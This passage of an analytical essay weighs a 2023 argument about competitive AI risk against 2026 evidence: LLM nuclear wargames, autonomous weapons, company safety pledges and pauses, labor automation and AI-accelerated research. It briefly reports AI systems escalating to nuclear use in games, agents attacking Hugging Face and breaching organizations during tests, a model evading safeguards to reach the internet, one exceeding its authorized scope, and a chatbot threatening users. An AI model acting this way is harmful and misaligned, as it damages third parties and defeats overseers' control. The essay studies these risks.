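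Payne's experiment also included accidents, which makes it the closest to the flash-war story. With a small probability, the program replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. The player whose action was replaced knew about the accident, but the opponent saw only the action. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games. Full strategic nuclear war broke out three times, and in two of those games it happened because an accident replaced a lesser action chosen by GPT-5.2. The actions it had chosen were already very dangerous, however: a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. The accidents turned severe escalation into total war, whereas the flash-war story begins with a false alarm in peacetime.

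Small changes to the setting greatly alter the results. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, though the two groups also had different scenarios. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports 320 games with four models. Under the basic rules, 65 percent of games ended in war. The share rose to 81 percent with more players and to 100 percent when the models knew that the game would last exactly ten periods, but fell to 42.5 percent when they could communicate. One model, Sonnet, started no wars under the basic rules or with communication. Cooperation unravels similarly in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when players know which round is last. The effect of communication lends some support to hotlines.

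Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that users can control much of this behavior. They repeated the neutral version of the 2024 game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Lowering its "temperature", the setting for randomness, almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Instructing it to consider ways to de-escalate cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But they tested only one model, with ten runs per setting, and it still escalated somewhat even with these changes. Since one instruction reduced escalation, instructions from a careless or frightened user could presumably increase it.

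The largest of these experiments suggests that unreliability may be a bigger problem than aggression. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, though every model chose actual use in less than 2 percent. When the researchers asked each escalation question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the questions, and for 24 percent a model switched between nuclear and non-nuclear options. The answers also varied with the country the model was advising, with nuclear options making up 31 percent of recommendations for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States.

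Jensen and colleagues caution that some of these differences may reflect real strategy, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Their study has no human answers for comparison. An earlier US–China wargame compared models with national-security experts, and Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive.

It is debatable how far these results apply to real command systems. Payne writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. A real system would have its own instructions, data and safeguards, and the players in these games lack the fear that may have restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. The games are also turn-based, so they cannot test the speed on which a flash war depends. A flash war could also start without an aggressive AI. If each side had a simple program that always answered an attack, a false alarm from one side's sensors would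 be enough.

The experiments are more relevant to the first step of the story, in which officials ask AIs for advice. Elbaum and Panter say developers are already building language-model tools to help senior officials plan for crises. If one of these tools recommends a nuclear threat on one run and restraint on the next, an official who asks only once will not know how arbitrary the answer was.

### Autonomy in weapons since 2023

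The overview predicted that militaries would keep handing life-or-death decisions to AIs, and they seem to be moving in that direction. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), released before a UN conference in November 2026, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign Stop Killer Robots cited growing reports that armies were testing and deploying autonomous weapons. These groups campaign for a ban, but news agencies describe a similar trend. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, mentions concerns about weapons with autonomous capabilities, under varying degrees of human oversight, in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. None of these reports describes a state that has let software decide to start or widen a war.

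Competition is only one reason for this delegation. A remotely controlled drone needs an operator and is useless when the enemy jams its radio link. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a drone that can finish an attack alone avoids both limits. Jamming is widespread in Ukraine, so an army there would want such drones even if it were certain that the enemy had none. Autonomous weapons can also spare soldiers' lives, which Hendrycks and colleagues fear will make leaders more willing to go to war.

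Jamming gives a military reason to let its drones guide themselves even if it knows that its rival will not automate. It would have little reason to automate retaliation in that case, because the main reason to respond in milliseconds is that the other side can attack that fast. An agreement between rivals could therefore do a lot to prevent automated retaliation but much less to keep self-guiding drones off the battlefield. The two are still linked, since large numbers of autonomous drones would speed up combat and make slow human command look more dangerous.

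A Pentagon directive requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not ban weapons that select their own targets. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, saying the models were not reliable enough, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Such a refusal slows a military down only if the company's competitors also refuse.

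### Human control of nuclear weapons and the UN talks

States have come closest to following the overview's recommendations in their policies on nuclear launch. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China affirmed this principle together in November 2024, though they agree on little else about military AI.

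These pledges make the worst version of the story less likely, but they are hard to verify. In the story, too, military leaders stress human control for years before gradually abandoning it. The pledges also cover only the final decision. An AI could still interpret the warning on which a president acts, and an automated exchange of conventional or cyber attacks could still leave leaders only minutes to make a nuclear decision.

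Efforts to limit other autonomous weapons have moved slowly. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, met in Geneva for a review conference. An expert group had already agreed on elements of possible rules. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and Khaama Press lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a new protocol, even though it was fighting a war in which such weapons are useful.

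The conference settled for two more years of work. The expert group will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

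The opposition of major military powers fits the overview's picture of rivals who cannot agree to stop, but they may be opposed because they distrust one another or because they want the weapons whatever others do. Verification would be hard in either case. A drone's software determines whether it waits for a person's approval before attacking, and an inspector could not learn that by counting drones.

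## How market rivalry weakens safety commitments

Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to affect AI developers in much the same way as it affects armies, although companies have less reason than states to accept a large risk of catastrophe. A company that loses a race loses customers and investors, while a state may fear losing a war. A government can also punish companies that accept such a risk.

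Suppose two companies have equally good models and one tests its model three months longer. Its rival sells during those months and can spend the income on chips and researchers, improving its chance of leading with the next model. Investors who want to back the leader will tend to favor the rival too. The slower company must then either cut its testing or lose influence over how the industry builds AI. Average safety standards fall in both cases, even if nobody at either company is reckless.

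Competition could also raise standards if buyers or employees prefer careful companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do. This probably works best for practices that outsiders can see, since few recruits or customers would know if a company had cut two weeks from its internal testing.

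Amodei accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is also real, and that Anthropic has the most influence when it leads, which speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races at once, one toward superintelligence and one toward Anthropic's own standard of safety. He thinks that standard is far too low, so he considers this a bad trade.

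### Early evidence from AI companies

The 2023 overview's first AI example is Microsoft's launch of an AI-powered search engine in February 2023. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today". In an internal email, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems that Microsoft could fix later. Within weeks, the search engine's chatbot threatened to harm users.

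The quotations are good evidence that rivalry made Microsoft hurry, but weaker evidence that hurrying caused the threats, since longer testing might not have found the problem. Schillace's reasoning also depends on mistakes being fixable. A company can fix a rude chatbot, but Hendrycks and colleagues worry that companies will keep rushing when they build systems whose failures can't be fixed.

Their other examples concern the structure of companies. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to be free of any need to make money. In 2019 it created a "capped-profit" structure, which limited investors' returns, because it needed capital to keep up with richer rivals. (It removed the cap in 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation.) Some safety-minded employees left and founded Anthropic, which at first concentrated on safety research and later accepted the "necessity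 of commercialization". Anthropic has since become much more commercial. On November 19, 2026, it listed its shares on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the safety values of people at these companies "do not stand a chance" against competitive pressure. The two histories support a narrower claim, that a frontier developer needs a lot of money and will change its structure to get it. They don't show that the developer then takes less care. Anthropic was already selling its models when it became the first company to publish a safety framework, in 2023.

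### The Pinto, the 737 MAX and Bhopal

Hendrycks and colleagues cite three disasters in older industries to show where competitive pressure can lead. Historians and investigators attribute each disaster to competition to a different degree.

In the overview's account of the Ford Pinto, Ford was losing sales to imported cars and planned a new model in only 25 months. A favorite saying of Ford's president was "Safety doesn't sell". The Pinto's fuel tank sat near the rear bumper and could explode in a rear-end collision. People died in the fires, and a jury found Ford liable.

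Scholars have disputed this story for decades. In 1991 the legal scholar Gary Schwartz argued that much of it was myth. Ford's notorious memo, which weighed the cost of a repair against the value of human lives, concerned a proposed federal rule for all cars, not a decision about the Pinto's tank. He also found that the Pinto's overall death rate was ordinary for a small car of its time, though he accepted that it did somewhat worse in rear-end fires. The sociologists Matthew Lee and David Ermann argued in 1999 that nobody at Ford had knowingly chosen to sell an unsafe car. In their view, engineers followed routines and norms common across the industry.

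If Lee and Ermann are right, the Pinto is a poor example of one company cutting corners to get ahead. It could still be an example of a whole industry settling on a low standard because no manufacturer gained by exceeding it. Consistent with the second reading, Ford modified the Pinto to meet a federal standard for fuel leaks in rear-end collisions when the standard took effect for 1977 models.

The Boeing 737 MAX fits the overview's argument best. Two crashes killed 346 people after Boeing added software, known as MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had been under great financial pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, which gave Boeing a strong reason to avoid requiring it.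 Competition explains Boeing's hurry well, but not why the regulator failed to catch the danger. The committee also blamed faulty technical assumptions, Boeing's concealment of information, and a regulator that had delegated much of its oversight to Boeing employees. Indonesian investigators of the first crash listed nine contributing factors, including a miscalibrated sensor.

In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide subsidiary's pesticide plant in Bhopal, killing thousands of people and injuring up to half a million more. Hendrycks and colleagues say the company had neglected maintenance and training to save money as profits fell, and that people often attribute this to competition. Most histories describe severe cost-cutting, although Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker. The plant was losing money largely because it sold much less pesticide than its owners had planned.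 Managers of a failing plant may skimp on maintenance whether or not a rival is about to overtake them, so Bhopal is better evidence about financial pressure in general than about racing.

All three cases also ended in disaster, which is why people remember them. To know how much competition raises the risk, one would have to count the companies that faced similar pressure and stayed safe, such as Airbus in the same market.

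### Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI companies' written safety policies allow a more direct test of whether rivalry weakens commitments. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would require. Anthropic committed to pause if a model was about to reach a level before its protections were ready. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI.

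In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem", an idea CAIS also uses. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. The overview had used Anthropic as an example and made almost exactly the same prediction.

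Anthropic added that the situation "has not yet arisen". No rival had forced it to choose between pausing and keeping its market position. It weakened the pledge because it expected to face that choice, which suggests that competition can affect a company's promises before it affects sales.

The pledge had also been weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund trace an escape clause through the earlier versions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version required only that a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself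 "to the mast".

The new policy keeps existing protections but changes how Anthropic sets future ones. Anthropic used to start with strict protections, which it might relax if competitors did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, protecting models from theft by hostile states is now a recommendation for the industry rather than one of Anthropic's own commitments. In stag hunt terms, Anthropic promises to cooperate if it is confident that the others will too. The appendix on competitors was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* in July 2026.

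Other developers have qualified their commitments in similar ways. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind presented its strongest protections as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that they would protect society only if all relevant companies adopted them.

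Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first but became more positive. They think the collective action problem is real, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also accept that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to notice danger, because declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger very expensive measures. The new policy requires regular public reports on risk and commits Anthropic to try to match a competitor's protections if they are more effective and cost about the same.

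The Center for AI Safety mainly worries that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting those risks would attract far less attention than a pause. Other companies may also copy the weaker commitments without publishing the reports. The Center says that if Anthropic believes its own argument about collective action, it should push harder for regulation.

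### The pauses of 2026

A few months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, the leading companies started to pause anyway.

| 2026 | Company | What it stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement-learning training, for two weeks | Its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training, for several weeks | Its models breached three organizations during tests |
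| September | OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models | An internal model evaded safeguards and reached the internet |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

These events contradict the overview's most strongly worded claim, that safety values have no chance against competition. Two companies that are rarely more than a few months apart stopped training their best models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that both acknowledged a competitive disadvantage from doing so.

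Still, most of the pauses followed an incident or a failed test. Anthropic's November delay is the clearest exception, but even there an earlier incident was part of the argument for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons to slow down: AIs had begun to speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

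The November delay was also limited. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that six weeks is "very substantial" in such a close race. If a company leads by three months, six weeks is half its lead. UA.News adds that smaller research projects continued inside Anthropic and would recover some, but far from all, of the lost time. But Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security.

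The delay is consistent with the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. But Anthropic may have judged that six weeks was enough. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on security by January. If Anthropic extended it while rivals released better models, that would be much stronger evidence against the overview than anything that happened in 2026.

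Rivals kept releasing models. In August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that AI companies had no formal agreement. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that by late November OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and Google's Gemini Neon was getting good reviews. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 therefore did not keep it out of the competition for long.

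The overview's argument also requires that caution cost the companies capital, which is less clear. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of its article, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay. A broker had recommended the shares that day and the company had joined a major stock index, so the rise is weak evidence of the delay's effect. Still, investors evidently did not panic. The article also cites the journalist Reed Albergotti, who thinks that slowing down suits the companies financially because each new generation of models costs so much more to build. If he is right, financial interest explains part of the restraint. A longer delay could be more expensive and might start to affect revenue in the second half of 2027.

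### Calls to bind everyone

The companies' public statements fit the idea that they want to slow down together. On September 9, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described OpenAI as looking for outside help. Three days later, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with China. Of these, he committed Anthropic only to admitting the evaluators. He argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The title of his proposal echoed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of frontier AI companies.

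Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed almost immediately. Altman also said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed a model over safety and security. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers train on, disagreed with Amodei and Altman. These replies were easy to give, and a company that is about to slow down anyway has an obvious interest in asking its rivals to do the same. But Anthropic and OpenAI are asking for rules that would also bind them, whereas a company in a pure prisoner's dilemma would want rules for its rivals and an exemption for itself.

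Their proposals of November 30 differ in how they would become binding. Amodei wants Congress to act. His plan, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* explains, would let government agencies or authorized auditors block models that pose an unacceptable risk. It would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait.

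In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want shared standards so that careful companies do not lose to careless ones. UA.News notes that they do not explain what the government would do or what would happen to violators. OpenAI also proposed that companies publish their models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a rough gauge of capability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which would make it hard to check whether a rival was obeying a limit.

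### How equally the existing rules bind competitors

Hendrycks and colleagues expect regulation to help most when it holds a company's competitors to the same standards. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act partly meet this condition because they are mandatory for the largest developers. Williams and Freund note that these laws built on company frameworks like Anthropic's.

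The two state laws mainly require a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The developer decides how strict the framework is. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and RAISE takes effect in January 2027. Such laws help against a company that secretly breaks its promises, but do little about one that openly promises less than its competitors.

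The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models sold in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice explains how they can comply. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies must still comply with the Act, but the detailed requirements for each may differ.

In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The signatories include most of the main American rivals, but press reports described the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a signatory that fears being overtaken can ignore it.

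Amodei's proposed federal law would come closer to the overview's condition. He wants it to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would burden its competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused the company in 2025 of "regulatory capture", or shaping rules for its own benefit. A draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress gave critics another argument when it became public in October 2026, and one of the company's lobbyists promised changes, including on whether federal law would override state law. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas voters are watching AI closely. The law's effects will depend heavily on which companies it covers. Amodei wants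 it to apply only to those at or near the frontier, but he would let regulators decide where that begins.

The companies cannot easily solve the problem themselves, because competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A federal law would remove that obstacle for American companies but would not bind Chinese ones. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. One 90-day wait would fit within that lead, but four in a row would take almost a year, so his plan also depends on slowing Chinese developers through export controls or an agreement with Beijing.

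## From replacing workers to depending on AI

Companies that buy AI compete too, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this competition could cause people to lose control of the economy even if nobody releases a hostile system. They compare a company that refuses to adopt AI to a clothing maker that weaves by hand while its rivals use industrial looms. In their story "Autonomous Economy," people start by letting AIs draft their emails and end up with an economy that no one can steer or switch off.

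### The steps of the story

People first delegate small tasks to AIs to save effort. The AIs do these well, so people give them more work and supervise them less. Companies then automate whole departments to cut costs, and their rivals copy them to keep up.

Hendrycks adds in the natural selection paper that managers check the AIs' work carefully at first but stop after months or years without needing to correct anything. Their instructions also become vaguer. If an AI has produced good targeted ads for a year from detailed descriptions, its company may simply ask for a new campaign based on past successes. The AI needs more freedom to carry out an order like that, so the company may give it access to bank accounts, control over other AIs and the power to hire and fire.

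By this point the AIs deal mostly with each other, and business moves too fast for people to follow. People respond by handing over more decisions, which speeds business up further. They have little reason to learn skills that AIs already have, and eventually they can no longer look after or govern themselves. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this loss of skill and knowledge "enfeeblement". Switching the AIs off would then mean losing services that no person knows how to provide.

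The story relies on competition more at some steps than at others.

| Step | Would it happen without rivals? | What rivals add |
|---|---|---|
| People delegate simple tasks | Yes, for convenience | Little |
| Companies automate departments | Often, to cut costs | Reluctant companies have to follow |
| Managers drop checks | Yes, once checking seems a waste of time | Careful companies have higher costs |
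| Instructions become open-ended | Yes, because they are easier to write | Pressure to give AIs more authority |
| Activity becomes too fast to follow | Less likely, since a company could set its own pace | Slow companies lose business |
| Skills decay | Yes, if people stop using them | Less time and money for training |
| Reversal becomes too costly | Yes, if nobody has the skills | Whoever goes back alone falls behind |

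Hendrycks and colleagues do not sort the steps this way, but they expect people to give up many functions "out of convenience". An agreement between rivals could therefore slow this process and make it easier to reverse, but it would not stop people from gradually coming to depend on AI.

It is easy to believe that managers would stop checking the AI's work, but this can be a mistake even when the AI has a perfect record. If a manager checks 300 pieces of work and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1 percent. (As a rule of thumb, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval is three divided by the number of checks.) A company that then let the AI do 100,000 similar tasks unchecked might get 1,000 errors. That may not matter for emails, but it matters much more if the company relies on the same record to let the AI move money or fire people.

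### Losing influence without losing skills

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives a different reason why people might lose control. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed people to function, which would no longer be true if AIs did most of what people now do.

Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want. If AIs did most of the work, wages would fall as a share of income and ordinary people's spending would have less effect on what companies produce. Culture currently spreads through people, who tend to drop ideas and habits that harm them badly. AIs that create and pass on much of a culture could keep such ideas alive. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives citizens some power over their rulers. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies,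 and used AIs to run its offices and police, would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

These losses can make each other worse. People who have lost their income have less to spend on politics, and companies that no longer need workers can spend more on lobbying against laws that would protect workers. The overview's account of dependence relies heavily on people becoming incapable, whereas in Kulveit's account a population could keep all its skills and still lose its influence because nobody needed those skills.

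The argument does not require AIs with goals of their own, since every AI could do exactly what its owner asked. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, apply the word "selfish" to any AI that automates a task and leaves many people jobless, whatever the AI intends. The AIs in *Gradual Disempowerment* would also be selfish in this broad sense, but calling them that would add nothing to the explanation.

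The most obvious reply is that people would still have property and votes, which they could use before they lost their influence. Norway, which already had strong democratic institutions, stayed democratic after it found oil, although its government could have relied less on its citizens' taxes. Its example suggests that countries should secure people's political and economic rights before automation goes far. Kulveit and his co-authors also call for strengthening human influence and for international coordination, since a country that acted alone to protect its people's role might fall behind.

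*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may be too simple, because mass unemployment could cause enough unrest to halt AI development, or bring in a government that restricts it, long before people lose the power to do either.

### What AIs can do on the Remote Labor Index

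The best direct test of whether AIs can replace workers is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which CAIS built with Scale AI. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as drawing a floor plan or animating an advertisement.

According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page, the researchers collected 550 projects from freelancers on Upwork and kept 240. They use 230 for scoring and publish the other ten. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. For each project, three human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

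The best agent passed 2.5 percent in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by July 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent in the November 10 ranking, compared with 21.3 for Opus 5.5 and 20.8 for GPT-6 Astra. The best score had therefore doubled about every three months. That pace can't continue much longer, since two more doublings would take the score past 100 percent.

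Some of the rise may come from more generous testing. The first agents could spend up to $30 on each project, whereas Fable 5 could spend up to $150. The July tests also added a second AI that criticized the first one's work and sent it back for revision. These are fair ways to measure what AIs can do, but they make the scores harder to compare over time. The $150 limit is also not far below the $200 that clients paid for the median project, so the July results do not show that AIs were always much cheaper.

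The researchers left out projects that required talking to clients or waiting a long time for results, so a score of 41 percent does not mean that AIs can do 41 percent of remote work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even high scores on such tests would not show that AIs could take over whole professions, because the tasks are well-defined and mostly self-contained. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the one that leads the Remote Labor Index, on actual tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

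The Center for AI Safety also found in July that projects that took people longer were not harder for AIs. AIs could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music. Many jobs include both kinds of task, so a company might automate much of an employee's work and still need the employee.

### Adoption and lost jobs

AIs' test results are weak evidence of how many companies use them. The US Census Bureau regularly surveys businesses about AI. On the same question, the share using it rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. A business can count as a user even if it uses AI very little. The figures also can't show whether businesses adopted AI because of their rivals, or whether those that refuse it are losing customers,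 as the overview predicts.

The best-known evidence of lost jobs comes from the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They use records from ADP, a large payroll company, to compare employment in jobs more and less exposed to AI. In their August 2026 update, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement.

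Critics point out that hiring in software and similar fields also fell because interest rates rose in 2022 and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The Stanford economists replied in 2025 that the gap remained when they excluded technology companies and accounted for changes that affected a whole company. In October 2025, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab looked at the US labor market as a whole and found no discernible disruption since ChatGPT's release. Both findings can be right, since young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. The Stanford result is reasonable evidence that AI has made it harder to start some careers, but much weaker evidence of the mass unemployment that the overview describes.

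Freelancers are easier to study because platforms record what clients pay for. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7 percent in the categories most exposed to language models. There, a freelancer's education, work history and ratings became about 7.8 percent less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful.

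The second result is relevant to enfeeblement. If clients pay less attention to skill, people have less reason to acquire it. The change is small so far, but the data end in March 2026, before most of the gains on the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November, is more positive, finding that demand is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work. Both companies benefit from good news about AI and freelancing, so independent studies deserve more weight.

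### Ten thousand AI researchers

Hendrycks and colleagues expect companies to automate AI research as well. They imagine an AI that can do world-class research. Its owner could make 10,000 copies, each working 100 times as fast as a person, and might get many decades of progress in a few months. At that speed, each copy would do 25 years of thinking in three months. Other states could also see such a speed-up as a military threat.

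But the illustration leaves out several bottlenecks in research. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and the 10,000 copies would need it too. Training a large model can take months no matter how fast its designers think. Good data may run short, someone has to check the results, and new ideas may become harder to find.

Even one bottleneck can greatly limit how much a project speeds up. If half of the project's time is spent waiting for experiments, making everything else 100 times faster would only make the project about twice as fast. If a tenth of the time is spent waiting, the project would be about nine times as fast. Extra copies of an AI could run more experiments at once, but only if they had more chips.

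In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and the percentages were based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

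Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times for that estimate. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, though it was very uncertain about that figure, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It also warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, so the measure could exaggerate the real improvement. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees with access to the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. Bottlenecks would explain why the company sped up much less than its employees reported for themselves, but so would employees overestimating their own productivity.

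METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Rivalry therefore makes it harder for the public to learn how quickly AI research is speeding up.

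Doubling the rate of progress is a serious change, but it falls far short of fitting decades of progress into months. People also still direct the research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, on METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic itself decides whether its models have crossed its threshold for automated research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz objects to the company's later decision that its next model had not crossed that threshold either.

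### Fewer checks and weaker skills

A company can replace workers with AI while its managers keep full control. Evidence that people are losing control would have to show that they check AIs less or can no longer do without them.

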